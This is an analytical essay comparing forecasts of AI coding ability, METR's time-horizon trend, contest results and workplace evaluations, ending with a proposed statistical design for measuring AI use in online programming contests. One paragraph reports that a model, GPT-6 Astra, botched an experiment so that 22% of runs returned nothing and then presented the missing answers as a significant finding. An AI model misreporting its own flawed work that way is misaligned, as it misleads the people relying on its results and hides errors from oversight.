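All four forecasts seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. The institute's forecast was the most accurate: it extended a measured trend in a straight line and missed by about four months. AtCoder and Nochide relied on their judgement of what is hard for models. The 15% forecast is harder to fault. If forecasters give twenty events a 15% chance each, about three should happen, so a single surprise is little evidence of bias.

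Forecasts of AI's software engineering ability have been both too low and too high. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, published predictions for the year. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra wrote that the software engineering ones already felt "much too conservative". But AI 2027, a widely read scenario from April 2025, overestimated progress. In the discussion under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a commenter pointed out that models had to score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the end of August 2025 to match the scenario. The best score was then about 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out.

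These examples are not a random sample, because people write more about predictions that surprised them than about forecasts that got the date right. A fair test would need a list of questions that forecasters answered with probabilities before each contest, including questions about events that didn't happen. Understanding AI wrote in July 2026 that people had probably just had their last realistic chance to beat the top AI models at a programming contest. That prediction could be included in a future test, since any rematch at AtCoder's finals could prove it wrong.

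### Contest dates beside METR's trend

METR's time horizon is the main alternative to contests as a measure of progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that it doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are largely software. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The table shows some of METR's measurements beside contest results from the same months.

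| Date | METR's 50% time horizon | Contest result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | About 1 hour | Agents solve half of the hacking puzzles that take people about an hour |
| July 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes (xAI's Grok 4) | OpenAI's model comes second in a ten-hour heuristic final |
| August to September 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | OpenAI's system solves all 12 ICPC problems, 11 of them with GPT-5 |
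| May to July 2026 | Above 16 hours, METR's tasks give unreliable measurements | OpenAI's system wins both AtCoder finals |
| November 2026 | Up to 27 hours, on the new tasks | – |

GPT-5's ICPC result is consistent with a time horizon of about two hours, even though the contest lasts five. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. ICPC problems can be shared out in the same way. The best human team spent 15 person-hours on 11 solutions, or about 80 minutes each, which is within GPT-5's horizon.

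The 2025 heuristic final is harder to reconcile with METR's time horizons. Contestants spent ten hours on a single problem, and OpenAI's model nearly won when the best public model had a horizon of under two hours. OpenAI's model was unreleased and probably stronger than the best public one. AtCoder also compares scores, whereas METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure, so a model can do well in the contest by making many small improvements quickly.

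METR's trend is better for extrapolation than contest results, because it puts every model on one scale and doesn't depend on an annual event. If a 27-hour horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach about 270 hours in a year, or nearly seven 40-hour weeks. The horizon grew from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is a doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace, it would reach about 195 hours. Even the longest AtCoder contests last only two weeks, so contests could not confirm either number.

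METR's trend also has weaknesses, because it depends on how long each task takes a person. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of these times for the new tasks are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move the date at which models reach a given horizon by about four months.

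The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimated trend also depends on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

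Contests can fill some of these gaps. Thousands of people attempt the same problems, so organisers can measure human times that METR has to estimate. The entrants include the best in the world, while METR's comparison group is skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience. AtCoder's finals also provided a comparison between AI and people when METR's old tasks had become too easy to measure the leading models.

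### From contests to jobs

METR's tasks and contest problems are both limited to self-contained work with answers a computer can check. The company Include Security, which tests clients' systems for flaws, has described how that work differs from a hacking contest.

A contest puzzle has one goal and a path to it that its author designed, while a security tester searches a large system for every flaw that matters, sometimes in millions of lines of code that the tester can't run. A contest team knows it has succeeded when it submits a correct flag. A tester who finds that strangers can read some data still has to learn whether the client meant the data to be public, and then explain to the client how serious each flaw is. A tester who strays into a system the client did not agree to include can also do real damage, whereas a contest team that breaks the rules risks disqualification.

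Include Security sells this kind of work, so it has a reason to stress the difference. But it also writes in its list that many successes at finding real flaws with AI came from people who turned the job into something like a puzzle, by narrowing the search and giving the model earlier examples of similar flaws. Contest results may therefore predict how well AI does on the parts of a job that people can turn into puzzles in this way.

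Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. According to Mantell and Stewart, the first round covered six models and 11 tasks, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards that Epoch sets for its employees. Hong and colleagues count this as failure, because a person would still have to find and fix every mistake.

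When GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models, it gave them too little room to write their answers, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. An automatic checker would have missed this mistake because the program ran without trouble. Only someone who understood the purpose of the experiment would have seen it.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, yet the two are almost tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Models with similar benchmark scores can evidently differ a lot on workplace tasks. The evidence covers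 a handful of tasks at one organisation, whose staff wrote the standards.

METR found a similar gap when it added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. But the gap is narrowing. According to Faisal, METR placed Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it.

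Naam (2026), an author and investor, tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's work with AI. Faisal reports that the horizon on real tasks at an 80% success rate was an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that estimates extending METR's trend were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

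The ratios are less precise than they look, because Naam compares measurements inside companies with extrapolated values, and employees may use older tools for easy work and give new models the tasks that are vague or need background knowledge. The direction of the gap is more certain, because OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

A model that does poorly in contests can still be useful. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment by a Microsoft team in which developers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a programming task 55.8% faster than those without it. Copilot's early models were much weaker than good contestants. An assistant can save time on routine code that a person checks, while a contest rewards solving the problem outright.

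Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates the task. Making a basic chart is short and self-contained, and a person can check the result at a glance, so it resembles a contest problem more than the other tasks do.

### A better way to measure diffusion

None of the existing studies separates the use of AI during contests from easier problems, better training and changes in who enters. Researchers could do so by comparing open online contests with proctored ones before and after a model's release, in what economists call a difference-in-differences study. The simplest version is

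outcome = contest effect + date effect + β × (online × after release)

The outcome might be the share of entrants who solve a medium-difficulty problem. The contest effect is the usual level of that outcome for that kind of contest, and the date effect is any change that affects both online and proctored contests, such as better training. "Online" is 1 for an online contest and 0 for a proctored one, and "after release" is 1 from the model's release onward and 0 before. β is the change in online contests after the release beyond the change in proctored contests.

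Suppose that 6% of entrants solve the problem in each kind of contest before the release. Afterwards, 7% solve it in proctored contests and 18% in online ones. The date effect is one percentage point, so without the new model about 7% would have solved it online. The remaining 11 points are β.

The researchers could then calculate a minimum for how many people used AI, even if they caught no one. One entrant's use can turn at most one failure into a success, so a rise of 11 percentage points means the release changed the result of at least 11% of online entrants. If random interviews showed that 20% had used the model, its average effect on users would be 11 / 0.2, or 55 percentage points.

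The number of contests limits the precision more than the number of entrants does, because problems vary between contests. Suppose the share of solvers typically differs by four points from one contest to the next. With ten online and five proctored contests on each side of the release, the 95% confidence interval for β would run from about 5 to 17 points. With only one proctored contest on each side, it would run from just below zero to about 23, even if a million people had entered online. Annual finals are therefore too rare to serve as the comparison group. Regional and local proctored contests would work better, and their entrants are also closer in ability to the people who compete online.

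Researchers could test whether online and proctored results would have moved together without the release by comparing them over the previous year. They could also repeat the calculation for months with no release, when β should be close to zero. The best test would be for organisers to set the same problems at the same hour in both settings. If online setters make their problems harder for AI and proctored setters do not, β will come out too low.

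β also leaves out what people learn from AI. If training with AI makes contestants better, it raises proctored results too, and the formula counts the improvement as part of the date effect.

For forecasting, the most useful number would come from repeating the study for several releases. Researchers could see how many weeks pass between a release and a rise in β, and whether that delay is getting shorter. Organisers would need to publish:

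- every registered person's result on each problem, with times, including people who registered and submitted nothing
- an anonymous code for each person that stays the same across online and proctored contests
- the number of people they checked, penalised and cleared on appeal each month, with reasons
- the dated text of every rule, and the date of every change in how they enforce it
- whether they tested each problem on a model, which model they used, and whether they replaced the problem
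- the results of random interviews or audits
- for declared AI entries, the model, its release date, its computing costs and every contest it entered, including the ones it did badly in

Codeforces already publishes much of the first item, as Pan and colleagues' collection of its logs shows. The anonymous code for each contestant is the hardest item to supply. Many on-site contests are small and publish names, so anyone could match a row in the data to a person, who may be a schoolchild. Organisers could instead share the list matching codes to names with a few researchers who agree to publish only totals.
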